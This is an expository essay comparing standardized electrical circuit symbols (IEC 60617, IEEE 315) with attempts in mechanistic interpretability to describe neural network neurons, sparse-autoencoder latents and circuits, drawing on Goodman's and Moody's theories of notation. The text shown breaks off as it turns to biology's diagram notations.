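# Standard symbols for neural network components: can learned systems be read like circuit diagrams?

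## Circuit diagrams, neural networks and the question of a shared notation

A circuit diagram is a drawing of an electrical circuit that uses standard symbols for the parts and lines for the connections between them. Engineers use these diagrams to design, build and repair equipment. Two parts at opposite ends of the page may sit side by side on the board, because the diagram shows how the parts are connected but little about where they are.

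Engineers can read circuit diagrams drawn by strangers because they all learned the same symbols. Two published standards, IEC 60617 from the International Electrotechnical Commission and IEEE 315 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, specify what each symbol means. IEEE's *Graphic Symbols for Electrical and Electronics Diagrams* (1975) defines a graphic symbol by the function of the part it represents. IEC's *Resistor, general symbol* (2001) pairs a rectangle with the function "restricting or stabilising", so a reader who sees the rectangle knows roughly what the part is for before seeing the device.

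Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, also consist of connected parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how these networks work inside, have borrowed the electrical vocabulary and draw "circuits" of boxes and arrows. If they could also borrow the idea of standard symbols, one person could draw part of a trained network and another could tell from the drawing what it does. Standardizing the symbols is difficult because nobody designed the network's parts.

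### What a trained network is made of

The smallest part of a neural network that people usually try to interpret is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and no constant, the inputs 3 and 1 give a total of 0.5, so its activation is 0.5. The inputs 1 and 3 give a total of −2.5, so its activation is zero. Once training ends, a network uses the same weights for every input but computes new activations each time it runs.

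A layer is a group of such units that process the same inputs in parallel. The list of their activations is the input to the next layer.

Training sets the weights of a neural network. A program starts with random values. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. People choose the layout of the layers, the data and the measure of error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

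An engineer who needs to limit a current picks a resistor to do it. The parts of a trained network are sets of numbers that happened to reduce the error during training. If a part has a function that anyone could name, somebody has to discover it after training, because the file of weights contains no record of it.

Most language models are transformers, and a transformer has a little more structure than a plain stack of layers. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer reads from this list, computes something, and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation, the list after two layers is

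h₂ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

where h₀ is the initial encoding, A₁ and A₂ are what the attention heads of each layer added, and M₁ and M₂ are what the MLP layers added. The stream is a running sum, in other words.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head uses learned weights to compute three shorter lists for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and writes the mixture into the stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. They expand the stream into a wider list, apply the nonlinear function to each entry, and shrink the result back down. People usually call the entries of that wider list the neurons of a language model, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal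 and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition.

Because all components add their outputs to one sum, each can in principle use the output of any earlier component, so a complete diagram would need a line from nearly every box to every later box. How strongly an attention head connects two tokens also depends on the text. Unlike a copper wire, which joins the same two parts whatever signal it carries, a head may connect the ninth token strongly to the fourth in one sentence and hardly at all in the next.

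### Features, latents and circuits

Everything above is exact, but it doesn't give the meaning of any particular number. To describe those meanings, researchers talk about features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the output the network is about to produce, that the network is thought to represent internally. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives examples including "this text is Python code" and "this text is a Bible verse". The term "feature" normally covers only properties that the network does represent, not ones it merely could represent.

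Nanda calls the idea of a feature fuzzy, and usage varies. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for a geometric structure inside the network whose activation predicts a concept and also affects how the network expresses it. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that satisfying formal definitions are elusive. The field's most basic word doesn't yet have a standard meaning, which is slightly awkward when the field also needs standard symbols.

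The tidiest arrangement would be one feature per neuron, but researchers who looked for this found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A list of n activations is a point in n-dimensional space, and a feature can correspond to any direction in that space, not just the axis of a single neuron. At most n directions can all be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly at right angles, and the interference between features may be tolerable if only a few are present at a time.

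This remains a hypothesis about language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image model on which much of the case rested. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons in language models and what those neurons contribute to the output. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the old observation that one neuron can handle several concepts, because it can contribute them on different occasions.

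If features do lie along overlapping directions, reading neurons one by one will miss them. The most popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the one under study. Its encoder turns a list of activations, h, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder has one learned direction for each entry of z, and it rebuilds the original by adding up the directions of the nonzero entries, each scaled by its value. In the standard version, training minimises

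‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many examples, where ĥ is the rebuilt list. The squared error punishes poor reconstruction. The sum of the absolute values in z punishes the use of many entries, and the constant λ sets how much that counts against accuracy.

Each entry of z is a latent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) distinguishes latents from features. A feature is a concept the model actually operates on, while a latent is a direction the autoencoder learned, which may encode a feature. Many papers use "feature" for both, which assumes that latents do encode features. The formula rewards reconstruction with few active entries, but it has no term for what a direction means or whether the network uses it.

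The reconstruction is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's true activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model's language performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Much of the information GPT-4 was using was evidently missing from the latents.

A circuit is a part of the network's computation, drawn as nodes and edges, that is said to produce a given behaviour. The nodes may be attention heads, MLP layers, neurons or latents, and researchers have not settled on which to use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Sparseness was one of the main reasons for preferring latents.

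The best-known example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads continue a repeated phrase. Suppose a text contains "Marlow Street" and later reaches "Marlow" again. The earlier head has already added information to the token "Street" that "Marlow" came just before it. At the new "Marlow", the later head uses that information to attend to "Street" and makes it more likely as the next word.

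Neural network circuits resemble electrical circuits less than the shared name suggests. An electrical schematic shows a device's actual connections, and omitting one is a mistake, whereas a network circuit includes only selected parts of the model. Nanda notes that almost every part of a model normally contributes a bit to a behaviour and some parts contribute far more, so whoever draws the circuit has to decide how large a contribution must be to be included. Some circuits describe a behaviour across a whole set of inputs, while others, including attribution graphs, trace the model's output on a single prompt.

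### Three tests for a notation

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition (breaking it into parts), description (proposing what each part does) and validation (checking the proposal). A notation depends on all of that work, and it also has to be legible to people who took no part in it. That gives three tests:

1. Agreement: do trained readers, working separately, take the symbol to mean the same thing?
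2. Definite reference: does the symbol pick out one component, so that anyone with the diagram and the network would end up at the same place?
3. Accuracy: does that component behave as the symbol's definition requires, including on inputs that played no part in choosing the symbol?

Engineers agree on a rectangle as the symbol for a resistor in a schematic. A designation printed beside it, such as R7, normally identifies one object on the board, and a meter across that object's leads will show whether its resistance matches the value on the drawing.

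For a network, the accuracy test usually requires an intervention. A researcher runs the model partway, changes one activation, lets the run continue, and sees what happens to the output. According to Barez and colleagues, switching a latent off should remove the corresponding concept from the model's responses, switching on that latent alone should produce the concept, and the effects should be confined to that concept. A latent can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For instance, if the network represents the same concept redundantly, switching off a single latent may change very little.

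A notation could pass the test of agreement and fail the others, because testing whether readers agree on a symbol doesn't involve the network. Suppose a committee decides that a triangle means "detects Python code" and trains a hundred people to read it. All hundred will read the triangle the same way, even if the network under study has no single component that the triangle could represent. The network might spread the property over hundreds of neurons, or respond to program code in general without separating out Python.

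Existing tools already produce milder cases. Barez and colleagues describe a latent that appears to detect words starting with S but fails to activate on "short", because a more specific latent for that word has taken over part of its direction. Readers would agree on what the label "starts with S" means, but it does not accurately describe how the latent responds to "short".

It can also be unclear what a symbol refers to. According to the same survey, two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same network and data but from different random starting points, often share fewer than half their latents, although the frequent and semantically clear ones tend to reappear. A symbol for an unshared latent refers to an entry in one SAE's dictionary, but it's hard to say what it refers to in the network.

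Individual neurons avoid that problem because each has a fixed address, but they can still be poorly described. Shone and Dunlap examined neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. A symbol based on that description would identify the right neuron but omit what it contributes in both cases.

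A committee can create agreement on symbols by decree. In electronics, this also goes a long way towards making diagrams accurate, because manufacturers build parts to match the definitions, and a resistor that doesn't restrict current is faulty and can be replaced. Neurons in a trained network aren't built to match a definition, so when the network and its diagram disagree, the diagram is wrong.

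## How IEC 60617 and IEEE 315 fix what a diagram means

IEC 60617, once a set of printed volumes, is now an online database with a separate record for every symbol. It was the first IEC standard to take that form. Each record has a drawing and about a page of short entries. The first record in the June 2024 snapshot of IEC's *Graphical symbols for diagrams* (2024) is for a plain line.

### The record for a line

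The line has the identity number S00001, the name "Connection, general symbol", the status "Standard" and a release date of 1 July 2001. Another field gives its item number in the printed edition, for readers who still use the book. Its alternative names are conductor, cable, line, transmission path and telecommunication line, so the same symbol can represent a centimetre of copper track or a telephone line between two towns.

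IEC classifies the line in three ways. Its shape class is "Lines", which helps readers look up an unfamiliar mark without knowing its name. Its function class is "Guiding or transporting". Its application class lists the kinds of drawing where it may appear: circuit, connection, function, installation and overview diagrams, and network maps.

The line has two application notes. One allows it to be as long as the layout needs, so its length has no meaning. The other lists what people may write beside it, including the voltage, the frequency, the number of conductors, their cross-section and the chemical symbol for the metal.

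Much of the record consists of links. IEC lists 64 symbols that contain the line. One of them, S00004, "Direct current circuit", adds the sign for direct current. Its example is a 110 V circuit with two aluminium conductors of 120 mm².

The resistor's rectangle, S00555, is part of 15 other symbols. One extra mark makes it an adjustable resistor, and a different mark makes it a varistor, whose resistance depends on the voltage across it. IEC uses "adjustability" to mean that something outside the device can set the value, and "variability" to mean that the value depends on factors inside it. A reader who has learned the basic marks can often work out a compound symbol on first sight.

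The function classes are coarse. The resistor's class, "Restricting or stabilising", also includes delay lines, which hold a signal back for a fixed time. It includes the heating element too, even though IEC has another class for things that provide radiant or thermal energy. The resistor's record contains no equation, value or tolerance, so a reader couldn't calculate a voltage from it alone.

### Two drawings for one meaning

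IEC 60617 has two symbols for a T-connection, the point where a conductor branches. S00019 shows plain lines that meet, and S00020 adds a dot at the junction. Each symbol's record lists the other as an alternative form. The standard also has three forms for a semiconductor region with several connections.

Having two drawings for joined conductors is harmless because both mean only that the conductors join, though engineers have slightly more to memorise. One drawing with two meanings would be dangerous, because two competent engineers could build different circuits from the same page.

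IEC allows a symbol to leave a detail unspecified. In a real installation, the branching wire has to end at a terminal, and an electrician may need to know whether that terminal is at the left or right end of the horizontal line. A plain T doesn't show this, but symbol S01414 does. IEC tells drafters to use S01414 when the location matters and the plain T otherwise.

Readers also have to know which visual differences matter. A coil can have any number of half-circles, and the outline of a logic element can have any proportions, but the triangle for an amplifier has to point in the direction of the signal. When two logic elements share an edge, the direction of that edge also has a meaning. An edge along the signal flow normally means that the elements have no logic connection, and an edge across it means that they have at least one. Deciding which differences matter is a central problem in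 the theory of notation, and IEC mostly deals with it note by note.

### How symbols get into the database

A validation team appointed by IEC's national members maintains the database. According to the catalogue page of IEC's *Graphical symbols for diagrams* (2024), the team handles requests from national committees and IEC technical committees to add or change symbols. An engineer who wants a new symbol therefore has to persuade one of those committees first. IEC also publishes guidance on designing symbols suitable for inclusion. When a symbol replaces an earlier one, its record lists the symbol it replaced. The record for the resistor's rectangle, for instance, lists S01355.

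The current edition of IEC's *Graphical symbols for diagrams*, dated 4 March 2026, contains more than 1,500 symbols. The 2024 catalogue page gave a figure of about 1,900, and neither listing explains the difference. The older figure may have counted identity numbers issued rather than symbols in use, since the numbers in the 2024 snapshot run past S01930 but have gaps (there is no S00556, for example).

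The IEC charges 710 Swiss francs for the first year's access to the IEC 60617 database (IEC, 2026). Most engineers presumably never open it. They learn the symbols from textbooks and colleagues, and pick them from menus in drawing software.

### IEEE 315 and the letters beside the symbols

IEEE approved the American standard, IEEE 315, on 4 September 1975 to replace a 1971 version, and the national standards bodies of the United States and Canada approved it within two months (IEEE, 1975). According to the foreword, industry and the US Department of Defense wanted one standard in place of separate documents that tended to differ. The committee also tried to match IEC's symbols, and it printed alternatives only where it could not get agreement on a single symbol. IEEE hoped that future editions would need fewer alternatives. American engineers still usually draw a resistor as a zigzag, while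 the IEC symbol is a rectangle.

No later edition appeared. IEEE's *Supplement to Graphic Symbols for Electrical and Electronics Diagrams* (1986) added new material from IEC, and IEEE reaffirmed the 1975 text in 1988 and 1993. On 7 November 2019 the standard became "Inactive-Reserved", the status IEEE gives to standards that have gone ten years without a revision. This change is administrative and doesn't mean a committee found fault with the symbols. Engineers kept using them.

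IEEE 315 also lists class letters, such as R for resistors and C for capacitors. A class letter followed by a number forms a reference designation, such as R1 or C2. Some parts have more than one permitted class letter code, so a diode may be CR or D. A companion standard, IEEE 200 (IEEE, 1975), set the rules for designations so that a single label would identify an item on the diagram, in the parts list and in the equipment. IEEE withdrew that standard in 1997, but designations like R1 and C2 still appear on almost every schematic.

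Someone repairing a device can find R1 on the diagram, look it up in the parts list to see what to buy, and then find "R1" printed beside the part on the board. Without designations, readers could agree on what the symbol means in a diagram with forty identical rectangles and still not know which part each rectangle refers to.

### A worked example: nine volts across two resistors

If a schematic shows a 9 V battery with two rectangles in series across it, labelled "R1, 1 kΩ" and "R2, 2 kΩ", a trained engineer can work out the voltage across R2 from the drawing alone. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik has held up this ability as an example to his own field.

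The resistors are in series, so the same current, I, flows through both. By Ohm's law, the voltage across a resistor is the current times the resistance. The two voltages have to add up to the battery's 9 V:

9 = I × 1000 + I × 2000

This gives a current of 0.003 A, or 3 mA. The voltage across R2 is therefore 0.003 × 2000 = 6 V, and R1 takes the other 3 V. Engineers call this arrangement a voltage divider, and for any supply voltage V the general formula is

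V₂ = V × R2 / (R1 + R2)

The standard supplied surprisingly little of what the engineer needed to get to 6 V:

| What the reader used | In this circuit | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Rectangles are resistors and lines are connections | The standard |
| Connections | R1 and R2 are in series across the battery | The designer, who drew them with the standard's lines |
| Values | 9 V, 1 kΩ and 2 kΩ | The designer, in text beside the symbols |
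| Component law | Voltage = current × resistance | Physics, which the reader learned in training |
| Circuit laws | The current is the same in both resistors, and their voltages add up to 9 V | Physics, again from training |

The calculation also assumed that the lines have no resistance, which the record for S00001 doesn't specify. Engineers learn that in training too. Without either standard, people could still learn to find the 6 V from a textbook that invented its own symbols. The calculation depends on resistors obeying Ohm's law, whichever symbols are used.

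If a third resistor, R3, also of 2 kΩ, is connected across R2, the two together behave like a single 1 kΩ resistor. The battery's voltage then divides equally between R1 and this pair, so the voltage across R2 falls to 4.5 V. R2's resistance is still 2 kΩ, and the current through it, now 2.25 mA, still equals its voltage divided by its resistance. Because a part follows the same rule even when its neighbours change the voltage across it, engineers can predict what a new circuit will do when they know beforehand only how the individual parts behave.

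### What manufacturers add

Resistors follow the rule because manufacturers make them to do so. An ordinary resistor's data sheet gives its tolerance, power rating, operating temperature range and how much its resistance changes as it warms up.

An engineer can use these figures to work out how wrong the diagram might be. With a tolerance of 5%, R1 could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05 kΩ and R2 anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1 kΩ, so the voltage across R2 in the original divider could be between 5.80 and 6.20 V. If the device needs a voltage closer to 6 V, the engineer can buy resistors with a tighter tolerance.

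Anyone can also test a resistor by itself. With 1 V across a 2 kΩ resistor, 0.5 mA should flow. Factories make such measurements before the part goes into a circuit. On an assembled board, some current may flow through other parts, so a technician first disconnects one lead to get an accurate reading. The result still holds when the resistor is reconnected, provided the circuit keeps it within its ratings.

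Some parts are less self-contained than a resistor. In a note on its analogue symbols, IEC warns that some devices may need particular external connections to perform the function shown. IEC also explains there that certain examples carry a specific manufacturer's type number because devices with the same generic number sometimes function differently depending on who made them.

### Logic symbols and labelled boxes

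Notation should work most easily in digital electronics, because the parts have exact functions. Nearly 300 records in IEC's database concern binary logic, and many of them, unlike the resistor's record, define how the part behaves as well as its symbol. One example is the rules for the J and K inputs of a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. When J alone becomes 1, the flip-flop stores a 1, and when K alone becomes 1, it stores a 0. An input at 0 has no effect. If both become 1 together, the stored bit changes to its opposite.

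It can do so because digital engineers treat a range of voltages as a single value. IEC's logic symbols apply to any physical quantity that has two distinct ranges. In the 5-volt TTL family of chips, for example, an input below 0.8 V counts as low and an input above 2 V counts as high. Manufacturers design the outputs to settle outside the gap between those two voltages. An output of 0.1 V therefore means the same as one of 0.3 V, and small errors disappear at each gate instead of building up.

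The rules still leave some things unspecified. Another kind of flip-flop has an S input, which stores a 1, and an R input, which stores a 0. IEC states that the symbol does not specify what happens when both are 1. Another mark identifies outputs that can drive heavier loads than usual, but drafters may omit it, so an unmarked output isn't necessarily an ordinary one.

The logic symbols come from part 12 of the old printed standard, and IEEE 91 set out essentially the same system for American engineers in 1984. Every element is a rectangle with a sign for its function, such as "&" for AND or "≥1" for OR. Letters and numbers, known as dependency notation, show how one input affects the others. The system was meant to let an engineer read the function of a fairly complicated chip from its symbol.

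Engineers adopted the rectangular symbols unevenly. Texas Instruments, a large chip maker, printed them in its data books, but many American engineers kept using the distinctive gate shapes they already had, such as a D-shaped outline for AND. A 1991 supplement to IEEE 91 allowed both sets, and both are still in use. The distinctive shapes are especially common in American textbooks, and the rectangles are more common in Europe.

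The rectangular system also takes some learning. IEC's definition of an enable input takes three paragraphs because the input's effect depends on what kind of outputs the element has. IEC recommends adding dependency notation where ambiguity could remain. The old shapes are quicker to read for a handful of simple gates, and neither set helps much with a very complex chip.

In IEC's examples of complex circuits, the drafter resorts to words, writing an indication of the function inside the outline and putting the chip's type number on a separate line to refer the reader to supporting documentation. The number may be left out only if something else on the diagram leads to the data sheet. The symbol still shows which chip to fit and where its inputs and outputs go, but most of what the chip does is described in a separate document.

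For a microprocessor, the data sheet isn't enough either. It lists the instructions the chip can carry out, but what the chip does in a particular product depends on the program in its memory. A thermostat and a toy could have identical schematics. Everyone would agree on what the box on the schematic stood for and which chip on the board it referred to, but they couldn't tell from it which of the two devices they had.

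### From drawings to hardware description languages

Chip designers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. A simple circuit for adding two 32-bit numbers needs about 160 gates, five per bit. A reader could trace every line in a diagram of these gates, all drawn with standard symbols, and still not notice that the circuit was an adder. In a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language but describes circuits, the designer can write `sum <= a + b` and let software generate the gates.

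The two best-known languages of this kind are VHDL and Verilog. VHDL grew out of a US Department of Defense programme. The department, which had also backed IEEE 315, wanted dependable descriptions of how the chips in its equipment behaved. IEEE made VHDL a standard in 1987 and Verilog in 1995. Engineers at first used such languages mainly to describe and simulate circuits. Once synthesis programs could turn the text into a network of gates, engineers rarely drew the gates of a large digital chip by hand.

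The standard for a hardware description language defines what each statement does, so a simulator can run the text and show the output for a chosen input. Engineers can also simulate a schematic of resistors and transistors, but someone first has to attach a mathematical model to each symbol because, as with the voltage divider, the drawing doesn't include the component laws.

Engineers still use schematics for circuit boards, and they sketch the top level of a chip as a few labelled boxes. For the detail inside the boxes, they rely on text and on programs that check whether the finished gates compute the same function as the designer's description. This check requires a description written before the chip existed, and nobody has written such a description for the inside of a trained network.

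## What a notation requires of the things it describes

Circuit symbols work partly because committees chose them well and partly because manufacturers build parts to match. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman set out what any system of symbols needs. He argued that people can perform the same symphony many times, while a painting has only one original, because music has a notation. A score determines which performances count as the work, and the same score can be recovered from each of them.

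The rectangles that engineers draw for resistors are separate marks but the same symbol, and any one of them could replace another. Goodman calls a group of interchangeable marks like this a "character". The things the symbol stands for, here all resistors, are its "compliance class".

### Goodman's five conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) lists Goodman's five conditions for a notation, two about the marks and three about what the marks mean.

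In a notation, no mark may belong to two symbols. A quarter note in a printed score can't also be a half note. In circuit diagrams, the IEC symbols for a fuse and a resistor are both rectangles, but the fuse has a line running lengthwise through it, which is enough to distinguish them. Painting has no fixed set of symbols, so no rule determines which other brushstrokes would count as copies of a given one.

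Readers must also be able, at least in principle, to tell which symbol a mark is. A notehead sits either on a line of the stave or in a space, so a musician only has to decide which. In a painting, any difference in colour may matter. Soldati (2013), in *Dance-Specific Aspects in the Symbol Theory of Nelson Goodman*, gives the example of Mark Rothko's reds, in which there is a third shade between any two, even if nobody can see the difference. Goodman calls such a system dense. Circuit diagrams would be dense too if the length of a resistor's rectangle stood for its resistance and any difference in length mattered, but engineers write the value in digits instead.

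Each symbol in a notation must have one meaning, though that meaning can be a large class, such as all resistors. English doesn't meet this requirement because "cape" can mean a piece of land or a piece of clothing. Pictures don't either, because a painted bald eagle may stand for a bird or for the United States. In a musical score, a notehead on a given line, with a given clef and key signature, stands for one pitch, and the plain rectangle stands for a resistor in every circuit diagram.

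The classes of things that different symbols stand for must not overlap. "Man" and "doctor" break this condition because some people are both, and so do two different portraits of the same sitter. Scores mostly meet it, although C sharp and D flat share a key on the piano, so a listener can't tell from the sound which one the composer wrote. In the IEC's symbols for circuit diagrams, resistors and capacitors are separate classes, but an adjustable resistor fits both its own symbol and the general resistor symbol, which strictly breaks the condition. Engineers can tolerate this overlap because every adjustable resistor is also a resistor.

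Finally, it must be possible in principle to tell which class a thing falls in. A singer's pitch varies continuously, so a score meets this condition only if musicians agree how far a pitch can be from a note and still count as that note. A portrait fails it if every difference in its outline matters, however small, because examining the sitter cannot show which of the infinitely many possible outlines is right. Real resistors have a little capacitance, but manufacturers keep it so small that in ordinary use nobody confuses them with capacitors.

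### Moody's four defects

Daniel Moody, an information systems researcher, wanted a similar match between symbols and meanings for a more practical reason. Software engineers draw a great many diagrams, and the people who designed their notations rarely explained why they had picked one shape over another. Moody, in *The “Physics” of Notations* (2009), proposed nine principles for doing better. One of them requires a one-to-one match between symbols and concepts, and a notation can depart from it in four ways:

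| Defect | What goes wrong | Example from electrical drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Several symbols have the same meaning | IEC's T-connections with and without a dot |
| Overload | One symbol has several meanings | Lines crossing without a dot, which meet in some old diagrams but not in modern ones |
| Excess | A mark has no meaning | A decorative frame around some of the parts |
| Deficit | A concept has no symbol | The value of a resistor |

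Some deficits are deliberate. Moody holds that people can distinguish only about six categories on any one visual property, such as shape, and suggests leaving some concepts to text when a notation would need too many symbols. Writing "2 kΩ" beside a resistor's rectangle is sensible because nobody could learn a separate symbol for every resistance.

To find the defects, an analyst needs a list of the concepts as well as the symbols. In *Towards the Operationalization of the Physics of Notations*, Cherchem (2014) found that researchers applied the principles differently because some points left room for intuition, and proposed ways of measuring two of the principles. The method counts one concept for each "metaclass", an entry in the formal definition of the modelling language. This works because the language's designers wrote that definition.

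Nobody has a list of the concepts a trained network uses. A symbol for a polysemantic neuron appears to have several meanings, but an analyst can't count them without first deciding what those concepts are, and different sparse autoencoders give different answers.

### Notations that break the rules

Goodman applied his conditions so strictly that a performance with one wrong note did not technically count as a performance of the work, a conclusion most musicians would find absurd. He argued that if one wrong note were acceptable, a chain of one-note changes could lead from Beethoven's Fifth Symphony to "Three Blind Mice".

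Dickson (2024), in *Musical Notation*, agrees with the philosopher Peter Kivy that Goodman's attempt to make strict logical sense of musical notation failed because the practice was too complicated. The composer Leoš Janáček wrote quarter notes as odd squiggles that fit no textbook shape, and musicians learn to read them. Dickson imagines another composer who uses the same squiggle for a half note. The shape would then belong to two symbols, but a musician who knew whose manuscript it was could presumably still read it.

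Mathematicians break the rules too. Schlimm, in *Mathematical Notations* (2024), points out that "2 · 3x" expresses multiplication in two ways, once with a dot and once by putting the 3 next to the x. A square root sign with a long bar both represents the operation and shows how much of the expression it applies to. Schlimm concludes that a working notation doesn't need a one-to-one match between symbols and meanings. Goodman had set aside questions such as how easy a notation is to handle as "engineering matters", but being able to manipulate the symbols is a large part of why mathematicians use notation.

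In *On the Theory of Musical Scores and Its Relation to Work Performance*, Carnota Méndez (2026) defends Goodman's theory of notation as a theory about knowledge, separate from Goodman's wider views about what symbols and works are. Carnota Méndez argues that this version deals with musical practice better than the rival account of Stephen Davies, who had called Goodman's theory disconnected from that practice.

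The critics seem right that people can read notations that break some of the conditions, because readers usually know something besides the symbol. Someone puzzled by one of Janáček's squiggles can check which reading makes the notes add up to a full bar, and an engineer who doubts a diagram can measure the part. A loose notation is riskier when readers have no other way to find out what a symbol should mean, as is often the case with components of a neural network.

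### What a committee can decide

A committee can meet the two conditions on marks by choosing shapes that look different, publishing them and teaching people to draw them clearly. It can also forbid giving a symbol a second meaning. But it can't settle as easily whether the classes overlap or whether people can sort real things into them, because that also depends on what the things are like.

Zoologists separate naming animals from classifying them. The *International Code of Zoological Nomenclature* prohibits using one name for two different groups of animals and permanently attaches each species name to a "type", usually a single preserved specimen. It explicitly leaves zoologists free to decide where one species ends and another begins.

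Suppose one zoologist thinks two named populations of beetles are a single species, and another thinks they are two. The first normally has to use the older name for all the beetles, while the second uses it for only one population. Both follow the Code and agree on which specimen the name belongs to, but they use the name for different sets of animals.

Goodman, quoted in Youngerman's *Movement Notation Systems as Conceptual Frameworks*, requires that an art's notation come from an "antecedent classification", meaning that people already sort performances into works before anyone writes the formal rules. Schlimm objects that Goodman assumes the subject matter is neatly divided in advance, which it often isn't.

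Dance shows the difficulty. Composers write scores for performers to follow, but choreographers rarely write their own, so a notator usually watches rehearsals and works out what each movement consists of. Two of the main systems, Benesh and Eshkol-Wachman, emphasise the positions in which movements end, while the Laban system generally records how the dancer gets there. Youngerman suggests that the best system may depend on the problem. Researchers who label the parts of a trained network are in a similar position to the notator, but they have no choreographer to ask.

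A committee could still draw sharp boundaries, but the resulting classes might not be useful. The best-known example is Goodman's "grue". A thing is grue if people observe it before some future date and find it green, or if they don't observe it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The definition is clear, but anyone who used it for predictions would expect emeralds dug up after that date to be blue.

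Goodman thought people prefer "green" because they have long used it successfully, and he denied that the world comes with a correct set of labels. Whether or not he was right, the symbols in a network diagram have to stand for classes that let a reader predict what components will do on new inputs. A committee can't make a class predictive by adopting it as a standard.

### Resistors vary too

One objection is that resistors don't divide neatly into distinct types either. Resistance varies continuously, but engineers use the same rectangle for different resistances and write the value beside it. Perhaps a symbol for a neural network component could have a number beside it too.

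*Analog and Digital* (Lewis, 1971) describes two kinds of variable resistor that could feed numbers into an analogue computer. One has a contact that slides along a wire, so it can have any resistance in its range. The other has a switch that connects a whole number of 1-ohm resistors. With the switch at 137, the resistance won't be exactly 137 ohms, because real 1-ohm resistors vary slightly, so the user rounds to the nearest ohm.

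Engineers can safely round resistor values because they know how much difference it makes. The standard series of 5% resistors includes 2.0 kΩ and 2.2 kΩ. A 2.0 kΩ part can measure as much as 2.10 kΩ and a 2.2 kΩ part as little as 2.09 kΩ, so a resistor of 2.095 kΩ fits both descriptions, which breaks Goodman's rule against overlap. In the 9 V divider with an exact 1 kΩ resistor as R1, the voltage across this part is 6.09 V. An engineer who took it for 2.0 kΩ would predict 6.00 V, and one who took it for 2.2 kΩ would predict 6.19 V, so each would be off by about a tenth of a volt.

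The general formula for a small error in R2 is

ΔV₂ ≈ V × R1 / (R1 + R2)² × ΔR2

which comes to about 1 volt per kilohm near R2 = 2 kΩ. The symbol tells the reader which law applies, the number fills in the one quantity that the law leaves open, and the law then shows how much an error in the number matters. A notation can absorb continuous variation of this kind, in which people know the law and only need the value of a parameter.

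A neuron's arithmetic fits this pattern. All ReLU neurons follow the same law, so a standard symbol with the weights and constant written beside it would let a reader calculate the activation for any input. In a large language model, the list would run to thousands of numbers per neuron, which is inconvenient but possible in principle. However, a reader wouldn't learn from the list that the neuron responds to Python code, for example, which is the sort of thing people want a symbol to convey.

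No known law goes with a symbol that means "detects Python code", so a reader who sees 0.8 written beside it can't work out how strongly the component will respond to a given script. A tolerance can't cover the errors either. A resistor whose resistance is 5% too high gives a current about 5% too low at any voltage within its ratings, whereas the "starts with S" latent described earlier misses "short". People can add that exception to the label, but they have no formula for the number of other exceptions.

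The boundary of "Python code" is a separate problem. A committee could define it as any text that follows Python's grammar. By this definition, the word "hello" is Python code because it is a valid expression, but a thousand-line program with one missing bracket isn't. The definition is precise, but there is little reason to expect a component of a language model to match it.

The committee could instead define the component as "on" when its activation is above 0.5. Activations of 0.49 and 0.51 would then belong to different classes, even though the next layer receives almost the same number. Lewis counts a stepped quantity as properly differentiated only if the underlying value stays away from the points where the steps change. Designers of logic chips ensure this by leaving a gap between the voltages for low and high. Ordinary training doesn't leave a gap around 0.5 or any other threshold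 a committee might choose.

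## Biology's attempt to draw systems that nobody designed

Nobody designed the parts of a living cell to match a definition, so biologists have to work out what a protein does, much as researchers do with the parts of a trained network. Since the 1990s, some biologists have tried to develop an equivalent of the circuit diagram for cells, with standard symbols and rules for reading them.

### A broken radio

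*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) makes the best-known argument for drawing biological systems with standard symbols. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, and more than 23,000 had appeared on a single protein, p53, whose purpose only seemed to get more mysterious. To find out what was going wrong, he imagined biologists applying their usual methods to a broken old transistor radio, which has about a hundred parts and which people already understand.

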